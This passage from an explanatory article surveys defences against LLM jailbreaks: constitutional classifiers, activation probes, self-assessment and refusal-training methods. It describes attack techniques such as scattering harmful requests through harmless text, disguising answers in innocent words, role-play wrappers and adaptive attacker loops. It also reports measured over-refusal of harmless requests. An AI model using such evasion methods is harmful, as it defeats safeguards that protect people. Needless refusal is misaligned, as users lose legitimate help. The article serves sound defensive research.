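together with a term for ordinary next-token prediction, which helps keep training stable. The sum is small when the classifier gives a high probability of harm throughout harmful answers and a low one throughout harmless answers. In use, the system cuts off the answer as soon as pₜ passes a threshold.

As in the WildJailbreak experiments, harmless examples helped the classifier catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Adding examples from the harmless categories improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already included the contractors' harmless text. This is probably because Anthropic sets the threshold to keep false alarms below a fixed limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

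Harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones can make training labels less reliable. Sharma and colleagues found this when they had a model automatically generate extra attacks and harmless requests, because many of the supposedly harmless requests were too close to the forbidden categories. They left the generated examples out of the training data for their second set of classifiers. They also got better results by starting from a base model than from one with safety training, which may already have taught the model a different definition of harm. Such a model might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, even when the rules cover only chemical weapons.

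### How well the first version worked

Anthropic first tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly every forbidden question in a field. About 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions. None found a method that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers.

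The contest had the same problem defining success. An automatic grader listed the key facts in answers from a model without safeguards, then counted how many of them appeared in each participant's answer. An answer counted as a success if it got at least half the usual score. Participants learned to reword the questions until they were nearly harmless, or to ask for very long answers that would pick up points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grader, and that the scores greatly overstated how useful many of their high-scoring answers would have been to an attacker.

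The team built the second set of classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, with expanded harmless categories and a smaller model. These classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

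The burden on chemists is much larger than that average suggests. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some of the errors came from limited capability in chemistry.

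In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system with these safeguards. For five days nobody completed all eight questions. Then four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who completed at least one question spent roughly 3,700 hours on the challenge. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the event, so attackers could keep refining a method. A company watching for repeated attempts might prevent that.

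### Reading the answer together with the conversation

Later testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks that scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, so that the input classifier misses it. Other attacks get the model to disguise its answer, for instance by using innocent words for dangerous chemicals. The answer then looks harmless to the output classifier, which has no access to the conversation that gave the words their meaning.

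The January 2026 version, Constitutional Classifiers++, therefore uses an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer along with the conversation before it. For example, a classifier can't determine whether four digits are harmful from the digits alone, but they may be if they answer a request for a customer's PIN.

Running this larger classifier on every token took about 50% more compute than the original pair. To reduce this, the team put a lighter classifier in front of it and passed on only suspicious exchanges. The lighter classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check and doesn't block the user. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, but its first stage checks whether the subject is biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

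The final design replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations the main model already computes while writing its answer. If aₜ is the list of activations at token t, the probe computes a score zₜ = w · aₜ + b, and σ converts that score into a probability of harm. Training adjusts only the weights w and the number b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

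The probe also needed a different way of using the labels. Take two versions of the bank play that are identical until the clerk speaks, one with a real PIN and one with an invented one. The first has the label 1 and the second has the label 0. The earlier formula counts every token equally, so it pushes the prediction for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead multiply the error at each token by a weight:

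wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ / τ)

Here s runs over all the positions in the answer, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. The team also averages each score over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block. In the harmful play, the opening has low scores and therefore little weight, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless until the PIN appears. In the harmless play, a high-scoring false alarm gets a high weight and a large penalty.

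When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system runs the separate classifier and combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks in tests than either did alone. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

The table below compares four systems that Anthropic tested with paid attackers. An attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

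| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

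The reduction in extra computing is large and easy to verify. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for the final system, down from 23.7% for the first version. The gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers found so few serious attacks that chance could explain the differences between systems, and the target questions and prizes also changed between tests.

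Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the reported drop happened before they introduced the exchange classifier or the probe.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of paid attempts. This offers limited reassurance, because experts outside the programme had already found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) then reported an attack that got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifier on three Claude models, while reducing the models' capabilities by less than 5%.

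### Changing the classifier without changing the model

Refusal training changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else. A developer can retrain a separate classifier, change its threshold or turn it off for particular users without changing those weights. Sharma and colleagues turned to classifiers partly because, in their early experiments, fine-tuning a model on successful attacks didn't reliably generalize to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

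A dispute in June 2026 showed how quickly a classifier can change. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government responded on June 12 by placing export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

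Anthropic maintained that the original finding was minor. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so an attack that gets past the classifier may reach only material in that margin. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this reading, but the dispute is the one Wan and colleagues describe. The model did something that its safeguards were supposed to stop, and the two sides disagreed about how much harm could follow.

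After the dispute, Anthropic proposed rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 regardless of the other factors.

This makes the rating depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before anyone else knew of the flaw, this output would have been rated severe. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would be rated 0. A developer who uses such ratings as training labels would have to revisit them as other tools improve.

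Anthropic has also used retraining to make a classifier less strict. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it had not yet built a classifier that could separate ordinary biology from dangerous work reliably enough. When the classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, so the user usually still gets an answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the other model.

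For the update, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but doesn't say how many it misses. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less from the update than people asking about their lab results.

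Separate classifiers also let a developer offer one model with different safeguards to different customers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. The classifiers also remain in place if an attacker persuades the main model not to refuse. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 this way, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it wasn't a true jailbreak because the independent classifiers still protected against the most dangerous uses.

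### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

Anthropic's newest published method uses the main model as the evaluator. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, then gives a one-sentence explanation. Like GLiGuard's labels, these entries record whether the request is harmful separately from whether the model complied.

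The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens. It should also improve as the main model does, whereas a small separate classifier can fall behind the model it monitors. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

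On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A 1% false-positive rate would be high for a system that blocks users, but is easier to accept when the flags help people decide which conversations to review. The stronger classifier was another model following a prompt, so the 78% measures agreement with that model, including any mistakes in its labels.

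## Training models to refuse harmful and disguised requests

A classifier may catch the scene with the customer's PIN, but the assistant behind it would still write such a scene. Refusal training is meant to change the assistant itself. The basic method is simple and needs few resources. The developer fine-tunes the model on a mix of harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers.

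### What a few hundred refusals teach

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four base models on 256 harmful requests with refusals and 1,024 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Base models have had no safety training, so most of what these models learned about refusing came from the 256 examples. Those examples were enough to teach the models to refuse undisguised requests. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

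The model did worse on disguised requests, complying with 19% of a sample from WildJailbreak. It also refused many harmless requests. It properly answered only 39% of the questions in XSTest and 41% of those in OKTest, two collections of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and declined to explain anything that might cause damage.

Refusal training can increase over-refusal even more in models that already have safety training. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, applied plain refusal training to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Refusals of reworded harmful requests rose from 22.1% to 36.0%, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, rose from 25.7% to 78.9%.

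Adding ordinary data doesn't necessarily reduce over-refusal. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on harmful requests alone, it refused 65.6% of OR-Bench-Hard. When they trained the same model with everyday harmless requests added, it refused 72.7%. The benign look-alikes in WildJailbreak did reduce over-refusal, probably because, unlike everyday requests, they resembled the harmful ones closely enough to teach the model to tell them apart.

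Refusal training sometimes makes a model easier to jailbreak. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes fine-tuning three small models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts. On a different multilingual test, jailbreaks then succeeded more often against all three models, by up to 16.6 percentage points.

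### Refusing partway through an answer

One reason basic refusal training fails is that refusals nearly always come in the first few words of a response. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found that 99.5% of the refusals by two Llama 3 models contained a phrase such as "Sorry" or "I cannot" within the first five tokens. A model trained on answers like these gets practice at declining at the start of a response, but none at stopping partway through a harmful one.

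In the bank's play, for example, the request may look like harmless creative writing, so the model starts writing the stage directions. The danger is obvious by the time the clerk is about to read out the PIN, but the model's training included no examples of an answer changing course at that point.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), uses three texts for each training item: a harmful request q, a refusal r and a harmful answer h. Training minimises

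−log P(r | q, h₁, …, hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)

The first term puts a random number of tokens from the harmful answer in front of the refusal and trains the model to continue with the refusal. The second term trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer. For a harmful answer of 100 tokens, the first term trains the switch to a refusal at one position, and the second trains it at 100. Neither term trains the model to predict the harmful text, which serves only as input.

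The researchers trained Llama 3 70B with 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instruction examples. Six kinds of attack then succeeded 8.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% after ordinary refusal training. Preference training on the same harmful answers reduced the rate only to 60.9%.

The second term accounted for most of the improvement on the hardest attacks. In one of them, the harmful request emerges only as the model completes a piece of code. After ordinary training, 86.0% of these attacks succeeded, and adding only the harmful openings gave a rate of 88.0%. Training the model to predict "sorry" throughout cut the rate to 28.0%, and combining the two methods cut it to 21.5%.

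A model that stops halfway may already have written something harmful, so the 2025 version of *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* also reports a stricter measure that counts an attack as successful if the response contains any harmful step. The average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%. Usually the model stopped after an agreeable opening, before writing anything harmful.

The 2025 version also reports an increase in over-refusal that the usual tests had not detected. Average scores for maths, general knowledge and chat had barely moved, from 81.9 to 81.4, but over-refusal on XSTest was 64.0%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary refusal training. Adding 200 borderline examples lowered it to 18.0% but raised the attack success rate to 13.2%. Those examples came from XSTest itself, and the researchers tested on the remainder, so the 18.0% probably understates over-refusal on unfamiliar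 harmless requests.

### Refusing because of a word

Kim and Kim traced much of the over-refusal in their own models to the stock phrase at the start. Most refusals in safety datasets combine a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with reasons for declining. The researchers had a model rewrite their 256 refusals in several forms, and trained a separate copy of each base model on every form. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, as shares of requests the model complied with:

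| Form of the refusals in training | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Reasons, then statement | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

For the bank, an answer in the last form would withhold the customer's PIN and explain that reading it out could let a stranger into the account. It would never include the phrase "I can't help with that".

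Safety was similar without the statements. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral-7B, while average compliance on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts fell by one point for both models. Because the model also answered far more harmless questions, a developer would probably accept this tradeoff for a general assistant, but perhaps not for one that handles weapons chemistry.

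The apology is only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim kept the reasons but put "Thank you for asking!" in front of each, the model still answered only 44% of XSTest. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the figure from 39% to 55%. Any fixed opening on the harmful examples seems to let the model learn which words in a request predict that opening, and rely less on what the request means.

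To test this, they chose five risky words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained one model for each. In each model's training data, only the answers to requests containing its word, about 51 of the 256, included a refusal statement. The other answers gave only reasons. The model trained with refusal statements on "shoot" requests answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", down from 88%, while its results for "drug" and "kill" hardly changed.

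The pattern was less clear for some other words. Compliance with "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% in the model trained on "money" statements, but it also fell to 42% in all four other models. For "kill", compliance fell by six percentage points, or three questions out of 50. The experiment supports the idea that models associate refusal with individual words, but it doesn't show precisely how strongly.

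These results might also explain some of DeRTa's over-refusal, since it trains the model to produce the same word, "sorry", at thousands of positions. Nobody has tried DeRTa with reasons instead of the apology.

### Measuring over-refusal

An over-refusal rate depends on which harmless requests the evaluator picked. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 25.7% of OR-Bench-Hard and 10.7% of the harmless questions in XSTest before Wu and colleagues trained it. The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Kim and Kim's judge counted partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures to comply, so their 39% would have been better if the judge had accepted hesitant answers.

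These tests use only prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. Most real requests do not, so the tests don't measure how often users are refused. This is why Anthropic's classifiers can refuse so little production traffic while models refuse tens of percent of the prompts in a benchmark. The benchmarks are better for comparing training methods and for estimating how much refusals affect people such as nurses or security researchers, whose ordinary questions often sound dangerous.

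*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, on harmless tasks that looked forbidden, such as repeating a password that its instructions described as not confidential. The model passed 79% of the tasks in the paper's own set and 91% in a set based on Tensor Trust, an online game about extracting and protecting passwords. Both sets mostly concern secrets and formatting rules, so the results are weak evidence of how the model treats questions on medicine or weapons.

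### How far a refusal spreads

A developer who trains a model to refuse the bank play also wants it to refuse the same request written as a screenplay, a puppet show or a radio drama. In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) measured how well such training carries over to new prompts. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 47 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, then tested them on 2,999 others, collecting ten answers to each.

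In all three models, the refusal rate after training depended strongly on a test prompt's distance from the nearest training prompt. This distance was calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for texts. Texts with similar content or style tend to have similar embeddings. The models refused at most one in 30 plain harmless requests, so they hadn't become reluctant to answer everything.

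The training was very light, with few examples and very few adjustable weights, and the effects of heavier training could well spread further. The main analysis also models the refusal rate after training, not the increase over the original model. If the original models already refused prompts near the training set more often, part of the relationship would not come from training. The direction of the finding is still believable, and it fits the gap between WildJailbreak's results on its own test prompts and on outside jailbreaks.

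Wang and colleagues also used a deliberately simple mathematical model to study a developer who keeps patching when each patch protects only against nearby attacks. All possible attacks are points on a circle of circumference 1. An evaluator has five attacks, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and reveals one per round. The developer trains the AI model on each attack when it appears, which protects it against any attack within a distance ε. The developer can also create one variation per round by moving a known attack a third of the way round the circle.

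A variation on the attack at 0 lands at 0.333, which is 1/15 away from the attack at 0.4. If ε is 0.08, the developer has therefore blocked an attack that nobody has tried yet, and three rounds are enough to cover all five. If ε is less than 1/15, no variation ever reaches a new attack. The developer's extra data is then useless, and each of the five attacks succeeds once. In the general version, with p attacks and variations that move 1/q of the circle, the threshold is

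ε* = gcd(p, q) / (pq)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Real prompts don't lie on a circle, so nobody should plug numbers into this formula. Its use is to show that a small change in how far training spreads can decide whether making variations of known attacks is worthwhile at all. It also shows why retesting a model on the attacks in its training data proves little: a model that has memorised five patches passes as easily as one that has learned the general rule.

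### Grouping requests by what they ask for

One way to make refusal generalize further is to show the model the same request in many disguises. Wu and colleagues put each of 250 harmful requests and 500 ordinary ones into the same seven kinds of disguise, such as role-play or translation. They also added two plain versions of every harmful request, for a total of 5,750 training examples.

Each training answer to a disguised request restates the request plainly, then gives the model's own earlier response to the plain version. In the play example, the answer would first state that the user wants a customer's PIN and then decline. The method needs no other model to write the answers, but the starting model must already refuse the plain requests.

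Training on this data alone made the model much safer but left over-refusal high, so the researchers tried two extensions. One of them, WIFA-Boost, adds a second round of training with the same harmful examples but with the ordinary requests in their original, undisguised form. When the two rounds were reversed, the model refused only 22.2% of reworded harmful requests, about the same as before any training.

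The other extension, A-GCRT, compares different disguises of one request during training. Right after the model has restated the request, the program computes a score

s = (highest score of any refusing word) − (highest score of any answering word)

A positive s means the model leans towards refusal. The program takes three disguised versions of the same request and adds two penalties to the usual training objective. The first is the variance of s across the three versions. The second is max(0, m − s̄) for harmful requests and max(0, m + s̄) for harmless ones, where s̄ is the average of s and m is a margin the developer sets. This second penalty applies when s̄ isn't far enough on the correct side of zero.

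Suppose the request for the PIN scores 6 as a translation exercise, 5 as a hypothetical and −2 as a play. The average of 3 leans towards refusal, but the variance is 12.7 because the request gets through as a play. With a margin of 5, the second penalty is 2. Training reduces both penalties mainly by raising the play's score. If the customer in the play is invented, the second penalty instead lowers the score, towards compliance.

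The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Reworded harmful requests refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Plain refusal training | 36.0% | 78.9% | 14.4% |
| Grouped data only | 63.6% | 69.7% | 20.0% |
| WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% | 20.9% |
| A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% | 16.3% |

A-GCRT roughly doubled refusals of harmful requests and reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, but it increased over-refusal on XSTest. With Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal instead rose on OR-Bench-Hard, from 30.9% to 38.9%, and fell on XSTest, from 14.4% to 12.9%. A developer who used only one of these tests could therefore conclude either that the method reduces over-refusal or that it increases it.

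The result is also sensitive to the margin, which is 5 in the figures above. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 29.3% with a margin of 2.5 and to 49.4% with a margin of 7.5. Wu and colleagues set the margin before they ran this comparison, so they didn't pick the best of several results, but a team using another model would probably have to search for a good value.

The protection carried over to other attacks. Averaged over three models, 15 attack families absent from training succeeded 47.2% of the time before training, 9.7% after WIFA-Boost and 12.4% after A-GCRT. For suffixes that a program optimised separately for each model, the corresponding figures were 47.1%, 8.9% and 21.8%.

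Wu and colleagues' ablations suggest that training on disguised harmless requests doesn't always reduce over-refusal. Adding them without the restated requests gave an over-refusal rate of 76.0%, compared with 72.7% when the harmless requests had no disguise. In WildJailbreak, disguised harmless requests nearly eliminated over-refusal, probably because they shared sensitive topics with the harmful ones. Wu and colleagues took theirs from a general instruction set, which can teach a model that a play isn't suspicious in itself, but not that a question about PINs may be innocent.

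### The same answer to plain and disguised requests

Consistency training goes further and drops the written refusals. Many models already refuse a harmful request when a user makes it plainly, so the developer only has to train the model to respond to the disguised version as it would to the plain one.

In an earlier form of the method, the model answers the plain request once, and the developer fine-tunes it to give that stored answer to the disguised request. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches a model to reproduce specific wording. In their version, the model writes its own answers throughout training.

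They begin with two identical copies of a model. One, the teacher, stays frozen. The other, the student, receives the disguised request x̃ and writes an answer y. The teacher doesn't write anything. It receives the plain request x and computes how probable each token of the student's answer would be as a reply to that. For each token, the program calculates

δₜ = log P_student(yₜ | earlier tokens, x̃) − log P_teacher(yₜ | earlier tokens, x)

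Suppose the student starts its reply to the play request with "Scene", which it gives a probability of 0.8. The teacher, whose prompt is a blunt demand for a customer's PIN, gives that word a probability of 0.001. The difference in log probabilities, δ, is about 6.7, and training makes "Scene" less likely as an opening. If the student instead writes "Sorry", the teacher gives the word a higher probability than the student did, so δ is negative and training makes the word more likely. The student thus gets a correction for every token of the answers it actually tends to give, whereas a stored refusal only provides a finished answer from another source.

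Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of each, then tested them on 100 other requests. The two methods performed similarly against a fixed list of jailbreaks. Before training, attacks succeeded on 32% to 38% of the requests. After training, they succeeded on 0% to 1% with the new method and 0% to 4% with the method with stored answers.

The two kinds of training gave different results when the attacks could adapt. The researchers trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it for eliciting harmful answers. It succeeded on 97% of the test requests against the untrained models, but on about 1% or fewer against the on-policy models. Against the models trained on stored answers, the detailed results show success rates of about 12% for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, with an average of 5% over all three models. The abstract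 implies 13%, and the introduction gives 87%, which is apparently the share of attacks that failed. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but the on-policy models do better in every version of the figures.

The stored-answer method also reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, and made the model over-refuse much more often. The on-policy version preserved a substantial part of those abilities. It takes more compute, because the student has to write new answers at every step, and it can't teach the student to refuse a harmful request that the teacher would answer even without a disguise.

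*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a related method that compares a model's internal activations, using a sparse autoencoder to break them down into a large number of separate features. The researchers averaged the features that Llama 3.1 8B produced on jailbreaks it had resisted, then trained the model so that jailbreaks which had worked would produce features closer to that average. Compliance fell from 46% to 7%, and accuracy on the exam-style MMLU benchmark dropped by only 0.09%. MMLU is a poor guide to side effects here, as DeRTa's results show. Its questions seldom resemble harmful requests, so a model can keep its score and still refuse many legitimate requests.

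### Training against an attacker that adapts

Consistency training updates the answers as the model changes, but in Han and colleagues' experiment the training attacks stayed the same. *IH-Challenge* describes how OpenAI made the attacks change as well. IH stands for instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources of a model's instructions. In OpenAI's version, the system message comes first, followed by the application's developer, the user, and material from tools, such as a web page.

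The ranking can be written as a procedure. Start with the set of all possible answers, B₀, and go through the sources from the top. If source i's instructions allow the set of answers Cᵢ, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, unless that leaves no answers, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose a bank's system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN, and a user asks for a play that contains it. The model can't follow both instructions, so it ignores the user's demand for the PIN. If the user then asks for the play in French, the model should write it in French, because that request doesn't conflict with the system message.

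Guo and colleagues used training tasks with simple rules that a few lines of code can check. Some tasks require the model to include a certain word, write only valid JSON (a standard data format) or never reveal a PIN. Others combine two to six such rules, or ask the model to pick out a piece of information and report it in a fixed format. The researchers left out jailbreaks for dangerous information, the obvious choice of training data, because only a person or another model can judge whether an answer is dangerous, and a model in reinforcement learning may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

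A language model wrote each task along with its grading code and some sample answers that should pass or fail. The researchers kept a task only if the code sorted the samples correctly, and then reviewed the tasks by hand. Each one has a gap where the attack belongs, and training fills it in a loop:

1. **Propose.** An attacking model without safety training reads the protected rule and writes a message meant to make the defending model break it.
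2. **Test.** A program puts the message into the task, gets an answer from the current version of the defender and runs the grading code. The attacker sees whether it worked.
3. **Revise.** The attacker uses the result to write a better message, and repeats the test until it stops or reaches a fixed limit.
4. **Update.** The defender answers the final message several times, the code grades each answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the defender's weights accordingly.

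The attacks get harder even though the attacker's weights never change. A message that fooled an earlier version of the defender may fail on the current one, so the attacker has to keep revising until it finds a message that works.

A defender could score well on all of this by refusing whenever it saw a password. The set therefore includes anti-over-refusal tasks, in which the request looks forbidden but the rules allow it, and refusing counts as a failure. One task gives the model a password and tells it that the password isn't confidential.

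OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini this way, mixing in some tasks on tool use and writing to preserve its general abilities.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Human red teamers' attacks resisted | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with safety rules in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections resisted | 44% | 100% |
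| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless look-alike tasks passed, own set | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless look-alike tasks passed, Tensor Trust | 91% | 90% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The drop in unsafe behaviour is the most interesting of these results because the training tasks contained no dangerous requests. A model trained to follow rules about emoji and PINs also became better at following written rules about harassment or illegal activity. But its system message contained those rules, so the 0.7% figure may not apply when a developer leaves them out.

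For the human test, 127 paid workers attacked the same types of task that the model had trained on. They could revise their attacks as often as they liked, and those who succeeded shared a bounty, usually $510. They succeeded about a third as often against the trained model as against the original, even though they made more attempts per task, an average of 52 compared with 33. Adding a second model to check the answers cut their success rate further, from 11.7% to 7.1%. The test shows that the training protects against inventive people, but not that the protection extends to other types of task.

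The training also lowered the scores in the last two rows, a decline that people using the model for ordinary work might notice, though scores for graduate-level science and competition mathematics stayed about the same. Guo and colleagues call the regressions slight, but a company with hundreds of millions of users might disagree, particularly if it repeated such training for several kinds of risk and the losses added up.

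Safety scores alone can be misleading because they can rise while a model becomes less helpful. Removing the anti-over-refusal tasks raised average robustness from 94.1% to 95.7% and the safety score from 95.7% to 97.4%. But it lowered the score on harmless look-alikes from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the adaptive attacker, because Guo and colleagues compared different mixtures of tasks but did not try the same training with a fixed list of attacks. The best argument for adaptive attacks comes from testing, where Han and colleagues' two methods looked almost equally good until the attacker could learn from its failures.

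A model stops adapting once its training ends, but attackers can keep improving. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this by freezing the improved GPT-5-Mini and training a new attacker, based on GPT-5 without its safeguards, to defeat it. The attacker had little success at first but improved steadily, and a second model checking the answers only slowed it down. The researchers suggest training attacker and defender together so that both keep adapting. They suspect this would work only if code does the grading, because with a less exact judge, both models could learn to get high grades while drifting away from real attacks and defences.

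## Lowering the probability of bad outputs

Refusal training mostly works by making a good answer more likely. A developer who also has the bad answer, such as the bank assistant's scene with the real PIN, can train the model to make that answer less likely. This requires a different loss (the number that training is meant to reduce), because the ordinary loss can't mark a text as unwanted.

### Penalising single tokens

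The simplest method is unlikelihood training. Hamdan and Yuret trace it to work from 2019 that tried to stop models from writing dull, repetitive text. For an unwanted token with probability p, the loss is

−log(1 − p)

The loss is 2.30 when the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on the unwanted tokens that the model is likely to write.

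Reversing ordinary training, so that it minimises log p, would push hardest on the tokens the model is least likely to write. A model gives every token a raw score before converting the scores to probabilities. The reversed loss pushes an unwanted token's score down with a force of 1 − p, while unlikelihood training pushes with a force of p. For a token at p = 0.01, those forces are 0.99 and 0.01. Because the reversed loss pushes harder as p falls, it would never reach a natural stopping point.

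Someone still has to decide which tokens are unwanted. In the play they are the four digits of the PIN, but in most harmful answers the harm isn't confined to a few specific tokens. The loss also doesn't specify what should replace an unwanted token. If the probability of the PIN's first digit falls from 0.9 to 0.01, other tokens gain a total of 0.89, and these could begin a refusal or another customer's PIN. Developers can influence which tokens gain by adding ordinary training on good text.

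### Comparing two answers with DPO

Direct preference optimization works on whole answers. Its loss for one preference pair is

−log σ( β × [ (log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)) − (log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

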